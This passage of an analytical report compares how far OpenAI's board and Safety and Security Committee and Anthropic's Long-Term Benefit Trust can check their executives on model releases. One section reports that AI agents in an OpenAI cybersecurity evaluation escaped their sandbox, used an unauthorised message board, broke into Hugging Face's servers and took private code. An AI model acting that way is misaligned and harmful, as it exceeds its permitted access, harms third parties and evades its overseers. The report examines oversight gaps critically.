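The directors had no duty to investors and could legally ignore their wishes, but this mattered less than it had seemed because OpenAI still needed the investors' money. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, which argued for the restructuring completed in 2025, treats the old arrangement as a handicap because it did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

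### Bad preparation or a weak structure?

One reply is that the structure was sound and the directors used it badly. Nadella described the dismissal as "amateur city". WilmerHale found that the directors had not foreseen the instability and had given key people no notice. The directors appointed Murati as interim chief executive, and she then tried to bring Altman back. A better prepared board might have begun with a discreet outside investigation, called Nadella before the announcement, published specific examples, and chosen a successor who supported the decision. Murati's testimony suggests that this might have worked, since she shared some of the directors' complaints and changed course mainly out of fear for the company.

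But each of these steps would have brought in more people, any of whom might have told Altman. The directors had exactly the four votes they needed, so they would have lost their majority if one had wavered after a call from Altman or an investor. Sutskever did change his mind within three days of the dismissal. Secrecy and haste made the dismissal possible, but they left the board with few supporters afterwards.

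Better preparation might have persuaded more staff to wait, and perhaps won the board better terms, but it would not have removed the employees' shares or Microsoft's licence. The reply is therefore partly right, but the structure made it unusually hard for any board to succeed. The directors had to act in secret against a popular chief executive and then quickly persuade hundreds of people to risk large sums of money. A board with more members, its own source of information and less drastic powers would not have needed to do all this at once.

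### The board against the six tests

The table applies the six tests for a safety veto to the release of GPT-4 Turbo, based mainly on Toner's testimony.

| | Nonprofit board | Deployment Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the release? | Yes, by order or by dismissing Altman | It was meant to review releases, but this one went ahead without it |
| Does it act beforehand? | Only if it knows in time | Only if someone submits the model |
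| Does it get information by right? | Yes, but in practice it relied on Altman | Only about models submitted to it |
| Can Altman remove or overrule its members? | Not legally, but three of four left as part of his return | Unknown, but he could say that no review was needed |
| Can he rewrite its powers? | Not alone | Unknown |
| Has anyone used or tested the power? | Yes, the dismissal lasted five days | Yes, companies released models without its approval |

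If Toner and Murati are right, Altman could avoid a review by the Deployment Safety Board by saying that the model didn't need one.

On paper, the nonprofit board was a better check on Altman, who had one vote in six and no shares that let him choose directors. Yet for those five days he came close to having owner control, because directors who opposed him could not keep their seats. Aprill and colleagues concluded that he had gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later urged California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company had in effect taken control of the nonprofit.

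Altman's power had limits, however. He had to accept an outside investigation and more than three months without a board seat. He would have avoided both if he had held the kind of voting power Musk has at SpaceX.

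## A committee that can halt releases: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2023 OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman, but they had no reliable way to hold back an individual model. OpenAI has since given the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, the power to require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays and met no resistance. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and there is no public sign that the committee took part in the decisions that preceded the break-in.

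### From advice to a power to halt

The board formed the committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations on safety and security. Four directors were named to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was thus helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's work, and the board did not have to follow the advice.

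After a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes, and in September 2024 OpenAI gave it a more independent membership. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone, but not Altman. According to The Decoder, senior managers would brief the committee on evaluations of major new models, and it had the power, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI dealt with its concerns. It is unclear from this wording whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

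Soon afterwards the committee nearly lost its importance, because OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. A year later both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's version in numbered clauses.

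### The committee's powers, clause by clause

Clause 11 lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a model's release, even where the risk thresholds in the company's own Preparedness Framework would permit it. Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that under this framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee could therefore stop the release of a model that had passed every test in the framework and won Altman's approval.

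Clause 9 goes beyond releases, confirming that the committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in both developing and deploying models. It also requires the company to sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area, consistent with its practice before the restructuring. "Effective" could mean something less formal than a required sign-off, such as a custom of holding a model until the committee has finished asking questions. The contract should clarify this, but OpenAI has not published it.

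Under Clause 8, OpenAI's company charter must require directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, instead of balancing interests as they usually would. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to the committee's members. If a two-month delay would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales, for example, a director could not oppose it on the grounds that shareholders would lose money. She could still argue that the sales would pay for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would get ahead, since both arguments concern the mission, and a court would struggle to tell whether those were her real reasons.

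The memorandum does not define "safety and security". Kolter, quoted by Fortune (2025), takes a broad view of safety that includes help with designing bioweapons, malicious cyberattacks and the effect of AI models on people's mental health. On that view, the committee could object to a system prompt that made ChatGPT encourage a suicidal user. It is much less clear that the committee could object to one that made ChatGPT praise Altman or favour a political party, the kind of change users have accused Musk of making to Grok.

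Clause 10 requires the chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives about safety and security. Kolter, the chair, should therefore know as much as the company's directors do, but the clause gives him no right to information that managers keep from them. In 2023 the directors' main complaint was that Altman had kept them badly informed.

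Clause 13 could help with this problem because it requires the company to give the nonprofit free access to the research, models and employees that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This may be a stronger right to information than the chair's seat at meetings, but someone at the nonprofit has to know what to ask for.

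By late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, clause 14 required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Until then, every director except Kolter could also have a duty to the company.

Delaware obtained nearly the same terms on the committee's powers, its chair and the second director. California must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and Delaware must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Neither notice requirement gives the state's attorney general a right to refuse the change.

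### Who can enforce the terms

California's memorandum is between Attorney General Bonta and the OpenAI nonprofit. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no fines, so Bonta would have to ask the court for an order to enforce it. He also kept all his other legal powers, and he agreed not to object only if OpenAI had told him everything material.

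The attorney general has some ways to check whether OpenAI is complying. Senior company staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the nonprofit's rights. He may hire experts to review such transactions at the nonprofit's expense. None of these terms requires OpenAI to tell him when the committee has blocked a model's release or when the company has ignored the committee.

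In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". California's memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it themselves. The nonprofit could enforce its contract with the company, but its directors would have to authorise the dispute, and most of them also help to run the company.

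Both attorneys general are elected officials whom Altman can't dismiss, which makes them more independent of him than anyone at OpenAI. But because they are outside the company and have many other duties, they are better placed to stop OpenAI from abolishing the committee than to notice that a manager has failed to consult it.

### Two requested delays

The best public evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. In the court transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused a delay, and that there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported live on the trial, also recorded the two formal requests.

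Kolter was under oath and had first-hand knowledge, so there is little reason to doubt that the delays happened. They show that the committee can slow a release without the kind of crisis that followed Altman's dismissal. The requests for data may matter at least as much as the formal ones. If OpenAI waits for the committee's final review, a question that takes two weeks to answer delays the release by two weeks without anyone ordering a halt.

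But Kolter described the committee requesting delays rather than ordering them, and he gave no example of managers refusing and the committee insisting. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Managers would find it much harder to accept a three-month delay to a flagship model, with a competitor about to release its own, than a week's delay to a minor one. Kolter also had a reason to present the committee's work favourably, because he was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was defending its record.

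OpenAI has not disclosed which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Outsiders also don't know whether the company changed either model before releasing it. Without those details, they can't tell whether the committee caught a dangerous flaw or waited for a late test report.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into parts of OpenAI's own network. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for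 the evaluation to measure the most its models could do.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with Axios and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff decide that the evaluation does not need to stop |
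| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an internal service to fail |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations after partial repairs |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
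| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping the evaluation on 27 June or keeping it stopped on 7 July. The first decision fell to whoever was on call. The second decision came after a known security incident, and OpenAI had at least a day or two to make it. But the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of this in May. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

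The staff's mistake is easier to see in hindsight. They had to assess an alert, and agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to look for weaknesses. But those agents had already gone beyond what OpenAI permitted, and the staff needed stronger evidence that the agents couldn't do so again before deciding to continue.

### The committee's part in the incident

All of the committee's known work on the incident came after OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July announcement that it was regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told reporters that the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses the risks of its models. The account OpenAI published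 on 26 August does not mention the committee.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the signs in May, the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. If nobody did, the committee had no chance to object; otherwise, it either accepted the risk or failed to act in time. The dates and subjects of its briefings would show whether it was told, and OpenAI could publish those without revealing how the agents got in.

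The committee probably had the formal power to stop the evaluation. Clause 11 allows it to require measures "up to and including" halting a release, and pausing a test seems a smaller step. Clause 9 also covers model development. But a model that OpenAI doesn't intend to release has no release date, which is when the committee would normally review it. To address this kind of gap, Stix and colleagues proposed a separate board for models used inside a company.

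Directors who meet occasionally can't be expected to answer a security alert at night. They could have decided in advance which events required staff to stop a test, and who had to approve a restart. The restart on 7 July would have been a sensible time to require that approval. Even so, the committee would have depended on a briefing from leaders who did not know what the May team had seen. Someone working for the committee, with access to both teams' reports, might have connected the two.

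### Staff, overlapping boards and secrecy

Not For Private Gain published its criticisms in September 2026. Its authors, who work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. But in a clause-by-clause assessment, they rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases and called Kolter's testimony encouraging.

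They rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with clause 8, because the Hugging Face incident and others cast doubt on whether the company was putting safety first. This is one of their weaker charges, because a poor decision by on-call staff does not show that the company's directors put profit ahead of the mission, and there is no public evidence that the directors considered the evaluation before the break-in.

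The criticism about staff is stronger. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It had no chief executive in September, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help the committee oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to reconcile with the power of the nonprofit's committee to halt the company's releases.

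The committee can draw on the company's own experts. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. These employees know the models far better than a small outside staff would, and Clause 13 lets the nonprofit ask for their help. But the clause does not make them independent. The company employs them, and a manager who wants a release can influence what they work on and how they present it.

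Employees can also approach the committee directly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to the committee and two other bodies after OpenAI dismissed them from their safety jobs. They wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the committee has lost some of the informal warnings that could make up for its lack of staff.

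The boards of the nonprofit and the company overlap almost completely. When Not For Private Gain was published, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of those six was D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024. His company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that also buy from OpenAI.

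Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Clause 8 forbids them to act on shareholders' interests in safety decisions, and the memorandum requires annual training on their duties to each board. These rules give a conscientious director a good reason to resist pressure. But the rules can't show what persuaded a director, and the other directors are most likely to know.

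Secrecy makes these problems harder to assess. OpenAI has published neither the contract required by clause 9 nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It points out that the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI has good reasons to withhold details of a dangerous capability or an unrepaired security flaw, but those reasons do not apply to the length of a past delay or the text of a governance contract.

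Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to answer these questions in its first annual public report on its mission. The memorandum requires such a report but does not require it to discuss the committee.

### OpenAI's changes after the incident

OpenAI's public statements only partly address the criticisms. In August it paused some training and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

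The 30-minute rule would probably have helped in June if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, since the suspicious activity was real. It also suits on-call staff better than a committee vote. But OpenAI did not say that the Safety and Security Committee would approve restarts or automatically hear about serious alerts.

In September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. He kept his government position as an adviser, and the OpenAI Foundation said he would take no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations in that job.

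Christiano has no vote on the company's board, so his appointment gives the nonprofit the second separate director that both attorneys general required. Delaware's terms call for two such directors. California's clause 14 refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which a strict reader might take to mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Not For Private Gain reads it as allowing any second director, which fits the clause's purpose better.

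His views also make him unlikely to approve whatever management wants. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not outputs of a precise model. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and said developers should slow down when necessary. He was encouraged that the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders were taking the problem seriously.

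Christiano brings expertise the committee needs, but adding one director does not give it a full-time staff. He wrote that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's work still does not meet that standard, because outsiders can't examine any of its decisions.

### The committee against the six tests

The table compares a public release with an internal evaluation like the one in July 2026.

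| | Public release | Internal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the committee stop it? | Yes | Probably, as a measure to reduce risk |
| Does it act beforehand? | Yes, for major releases | No sign that it did in 2026 |
| Does it get information by right? | Yes, through briefings and the company's board | Yes, but only if the board hears of it or the committee asks |
| Can Altman remove or overrule its members? | Not alone, but the nonprofit's board may be able to | The same |
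| Can he rewrite its powers? | Not alone, and removing the power to halt releases would break the memorandum | Not alone, but the limits of this power are less clear |
| Has anyone used or tested the power? | Yes, through two formal requests for delay | Not publicly known before the break-in |

The most likely way to override the committee is to replace its members. A board normally decides who sits on its committees, and the nonprofit's board had 11 directors, including Altman, after Christiano joined. If Altman wanted to release a model and the committee refused, he would need five other directors to support replacing the members who objected. Eight of the other ten also sit on the company's board. California's memorandum requires notice before the nonprofit materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it changes the members. The chair must still be someone outside the company's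 board, but the memorandum does not require that it be Kolter.

A director who helped remove the objectors for profit would break the duty in clause 8, and the attorneys general could challenge the decision. They would first have to hear about it and find evidence of the motive. Kolter and Christiano could make that more likely by objecting publicly.

The committee can block a model without removing Altman, so it gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt than the board did when it fired him in 2023. They would have more reason if the committee halted a flagship model for months while OpenAI was preparing to go public, which it reportedly plans to do by 2027. Both groups would again have a great deal of money at stake, and the directors would have to decide whether to support the committee.

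## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's founders gave the power to elect most of the company's directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders hold a majority of the general shareholder votes, but they can't use them to dismiss the trustees or the directors the trustees elect. The trust is therefore harder to override than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A majority of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can probably replace that committee's members. But the trust has no known power to block a release itself and has never publicly opposed management.

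### The trustees and their majority

The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of shares that Anthropic created in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that these shares let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic tied the increases to time and the amount of money it raised. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner.

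The trust has seats for five trustees and had four in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Each trustee serves a one-year term, with no limit on renewals. When the trust is full, three trustees are enough to win a vote, so they can decide who joins the trust and, for the most part, who holds a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board.

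### Five classes of share

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of shares and offered only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
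| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Because the founders control that vote, Anthropic qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, even though the founders can't elect most of its board.

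Class F is a single share, and its 50.1% doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own. At SpaceX or Meta, a founder who gives away enough shares eventually loses votes. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Selling new shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' votes either.

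The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, so with ordinary super-voting shares they would have had to choose between keeping their pledge and keeping control. The prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Investors have to take that judgement on trust. Even after giving away 80%, the founders would still have a good deal to lose from bad decisions. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and would keep about $4 billion worth.

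### If the founders disagree or leave

The founders' company casts its 50.1% as a block, and a majority of its seven members decides how. Any four members can therefore control that block, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a cofounder, is not a member.

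If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of the public Class A shareholders. If 60% of the Class A votes support a board candidate and 40% oppose her, for example, the founders' votes also split 60 to 40. The public shareholders then in effect decide the election, which gives them much more influence than they normally have.

Only founders who remain in the company that holds the share count toward the majority, so if only three were left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the general votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. The founders may also choose to end the arrangement ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article.

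### Large investors without votes

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest business partners, have almost no formal say because they hold Class N shares. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, not counting some extra shares sold by the banks. If Amazon sold its stake to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A and gain votes. This would reduce the voting power of the other Class A shareholders but not that of the founders.

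Seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. But such relationships can matter in a crisis, as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

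### Who would win a vote on the board

In late October 2026, six people sat on Anthropic's board. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held the three seats that the trust doesn't fill. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the cofounder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. The fourth seat that the trust fills had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

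When all seven seats are filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three if they vote together. They could order Anthropic not to release a model. They could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, although he would remain a director if the founders continued to support him. The founders could not use their 50.1% to reverse either decision, because those votes don't elect the directors who made it. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg could replace a board that dismissed him.

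Because one of the trust's seats is empty, each side has three directors and a vote can end in a tie. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the charter Anthropic adopted in September, before the listing, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, Amodei and two allies could have approved a release over the objections of all three of the trust's directors. He probably couldn't have used it to save his own job, since he would have had an obvious conflict. The trust could restore its majority by filling the empty seat.

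Employees can also affect the trust's majority. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust elects this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the matter to a staff vote. 凤凰网 says this appears to make employee power, which brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, a formal part of Anthropic's structure.

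That one seat could decide a serious dispute. Suppose the trustees want to stop a release, but the designated director supports management. The trustees try to replace the director, but the committee refuses and the employees vote to keep the director. The board then votes four to three for the release, and it goes ahead. Replacing the three directors who sided with the trustees would not change the result.

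The employee vote might also protect the company from bad trustees. If three trustees tried to give that seat to a friend with no relevant experience, the committee and staff could stop them. But the staff who vote may own shares whose value depends on the release, so they are not neutral judges of whether it is safe.

### Could the founders remove the trust?

No public rule lets the founders remove the trust by themselves. The September charter had no provision that let other shareholders overrule the trust. They could convert its special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and the approval of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any way of ending the trust without its consent must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time.

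A paper discussed by Fortune (2026) considered Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's but had already noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could act as a "kill switch". After the prospectus came out, 凤凰网 put the threshold at 85% of ordinary shareholders. The trust can also withdraw voluntarily if the board approves.

The 85% figure leaves an important detail unclear, because 凤凰网 gives it while describing the period after the founders' special share has gone. If the share's votes count towards the threshold while it exists, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points. The Class A shares carry 49.9%, so the proportion of those votes that they need is

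(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 70%.

Shareholders with just over 30% of the Class A votes could then save the trust. If only the Class A shares count, the founders need 85% of those votes, and their special share doesn't help them get there. Either way, the founders could use their own Class A shares, but they would still need the support of many other investors.

Such a majority is possible but hard to assemble. Large funds might support ending the trust if it had blocked a profitable model for a year. Small shareholders often don't vote, which helps the trust if the threshold is a percentage of all votes rather than of votes cast. The trustees would also have time to explain their decisions, since a campaign among a listed company's shareholders is hard to keep secret.

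The trust is less secure if its own directors lose confidence in it or its trustees don't want to use their powers. Neither requires a shareholder vote. The founders could persuade one of the four directors to vote with them, which is probably easier than persuading 70% of the investors.

### Choosing directors is not approving models

No public document describing the trust gives it the final decision on releasing a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or setting strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. The trustees don't approve Claude's system prompts, filters or individual refusals.

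Other descriptions make the trust sound more powerful. Anthropic has called it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. These descriptions are accurate if they mean that the trust can elect directors who will stop a decision, but they would mislead readers who took them to mean that the trustees must approve a release.

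The board has a stronger claim to the final say over releases, because it can order executives not to release a model. But that power doesn't require executives to ask the board first. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" leaving such decisions to the board. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives executives a procedure for assessing new models, but it doesn't give the trust the job of approving releases.

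Suppose management plans to release a model on Monday and the trustees hear on Friday that it could help people attack power stations. They can phone Amodei and ask him to wait. If he refuses, they can phone their directors, who can call an emergency meeting and vote to stop him. If one of those directors is undecided, the trustees can try to replace that person over the weekend, unless he or she is the designated director. The trust could therefore stop the release in time, but several people would have to agree quickly, whereas a body whose approval was required could stop it by doing nothing.

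The trust's power is better suited to long-running disagreements. If management repeatedly released models that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could choose directors who would demand test results, change the company's rules or appoint a new chief executive.

### The trust's record

The trust's best-documented activity is making appointments. It chose Narasimhan in April 2026, and Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant for a director who may have to decide whether the evidence on a product is good enough.

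The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, which according to loops include transferring control of a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. This notice is presumably meant to give the trustees time to object through their directors. Trustees reportedly hear about model launches in advance too. The value of such notice depends on its contents, since trustees would learn much less from a launch date and a two-page summary than from the test results and the names of any staff who disagreed.

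The most specific report of the trust's influence on a release concerns Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic at first released it only to selected users, and trustees reportedly encouraged this limit. This suggests that management discussed at least one important release with the trustees while there was still time to change the plan.

The case doesn't show that the trustees changed anything. Anthropic may already have preferred a limited rollout, since a model that finds flaws can also help people who want to exploit them. Better evidence of influence would be that Anthropic had planned a wider release and changed the plan after the trustees objected. Even that would show only that management listened to advice, not what happens when management rejects it.

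### Doubts about the trustees, and the replies

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen every new member since. Frazier said this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic's founders were the obvious people to choose the first five trustees, of whom only Shah remained by October 2026. The original five also included Paul Christiano, whose warnings about AI make it hard to argue that the founders picked only people who would approve of everything. But turnover doesn't entirely remove the founders' influence, because people tend to appoint successors whose judgement they share, and Anthropic's executives advise and meet the trustees as part of their work.

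Independence from the founders might also have a drawback, because trustees who distrusted Anthropic's leaders on principle could damage a company that was behaving well. The structure works best if the trustees know the founders well enough to understand their plans and are still willing to vote against them. Outsiders can more easily confirm that the trustees own no Anthropic shares than judge whether they are willing to vote against the founders.

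The empty seats are a more practical problem. Two of the original trustees left between December 2023 and April 2024, and the trust didn't announce Fontaine's appointment until June 2025. It also left one of its four board seats vacant from May 2026 until at least late October, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. All four seats had been filled for at most a few weeks before that, since Narasimhan joined in April and Kreps left in May.

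The trustees may have been looking for someone with rare expertise and no conflicts of interest, a search that can take months because many experts in the industry work for competitors. A poor appointment might do more harm than a vacancy. But while the seat stayed empty, the trust had only half of the directors, despite its right to a majority. The trustees could have appointed a competent temporary director and continued their search.

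Critics can also point out that the trust has never publicly opposed management. This is weak evidence of timidity, as it is for a committee that has never refused a model, and the trust has had the right to a board majority only since February 2026. Still, outsiders can't count the lack of public opposition as a success, and the trust has less of a record than OpenAI's committee, whose chair described under oath two requests for delay.

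Publishing more documents would settle some of these doubts. loops asked for the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint. Anthropic could also say how often the trustees meet, which launches they reviewed and whether any plan changed afterwards. It could do all this without revealing a model's dangerous capabilities.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

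DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sought similar protection after Google bought it in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure. One idea was a legal form that nonprofit groups use. The founders argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

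Google ended the talks, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder and chief executive, told staff in the spring of 2021 that the effort was over. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, and most of its members would be senior executives at Google, which owned DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to leave. Google owned the company and covered its losses, which came to about £477 million in 2019. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they still ran an independent company, and later investors had to accept it if they wanted shares. Google now owns a large part of Anthropic but has no vote on general matters.

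The comparison supports creating a check before an owner has a reason to resist it. It doesn't show that Anthropic's trust would succeed at its harder task, restraining the leaders who created it. DeepMind's founders wanted protection from a parent company, and independence might have left them freer to do as they liked.

### The trust against the six tests

The table applies the tests to the release of a new model by Anthropic's management.

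| | Trust | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the release? | Only through directors | Yes, by majority vote |
| Does it act beforehand? | It can advise if it hears in time | Yes, if it knows of the plan, but no known rule requires its approval |
| Does it get information by right? | Notice of certain actions | Yes, although it relies on management for much of it |
| Can the founders remove or overrule its members? | No, the trustees choose one another | Only the three whom the general vote elects |
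| Can the founders rewrite its powers? | Not alone | Not alone where the trust's rights are concerned |
| Has anyone used or tested the power? | It has elected directors, but no dispute with management is publicly known | No refusal of a release is publicly known |

The fourth and fifth answers are the trust's main strength. Unlike Musk, who could replace SpaceX's directors by signing a document, Dario Amodei can't replace the trustees that way. The founders don't have owner control as long as the directors elected by the trust are in place and willing to oppose them.

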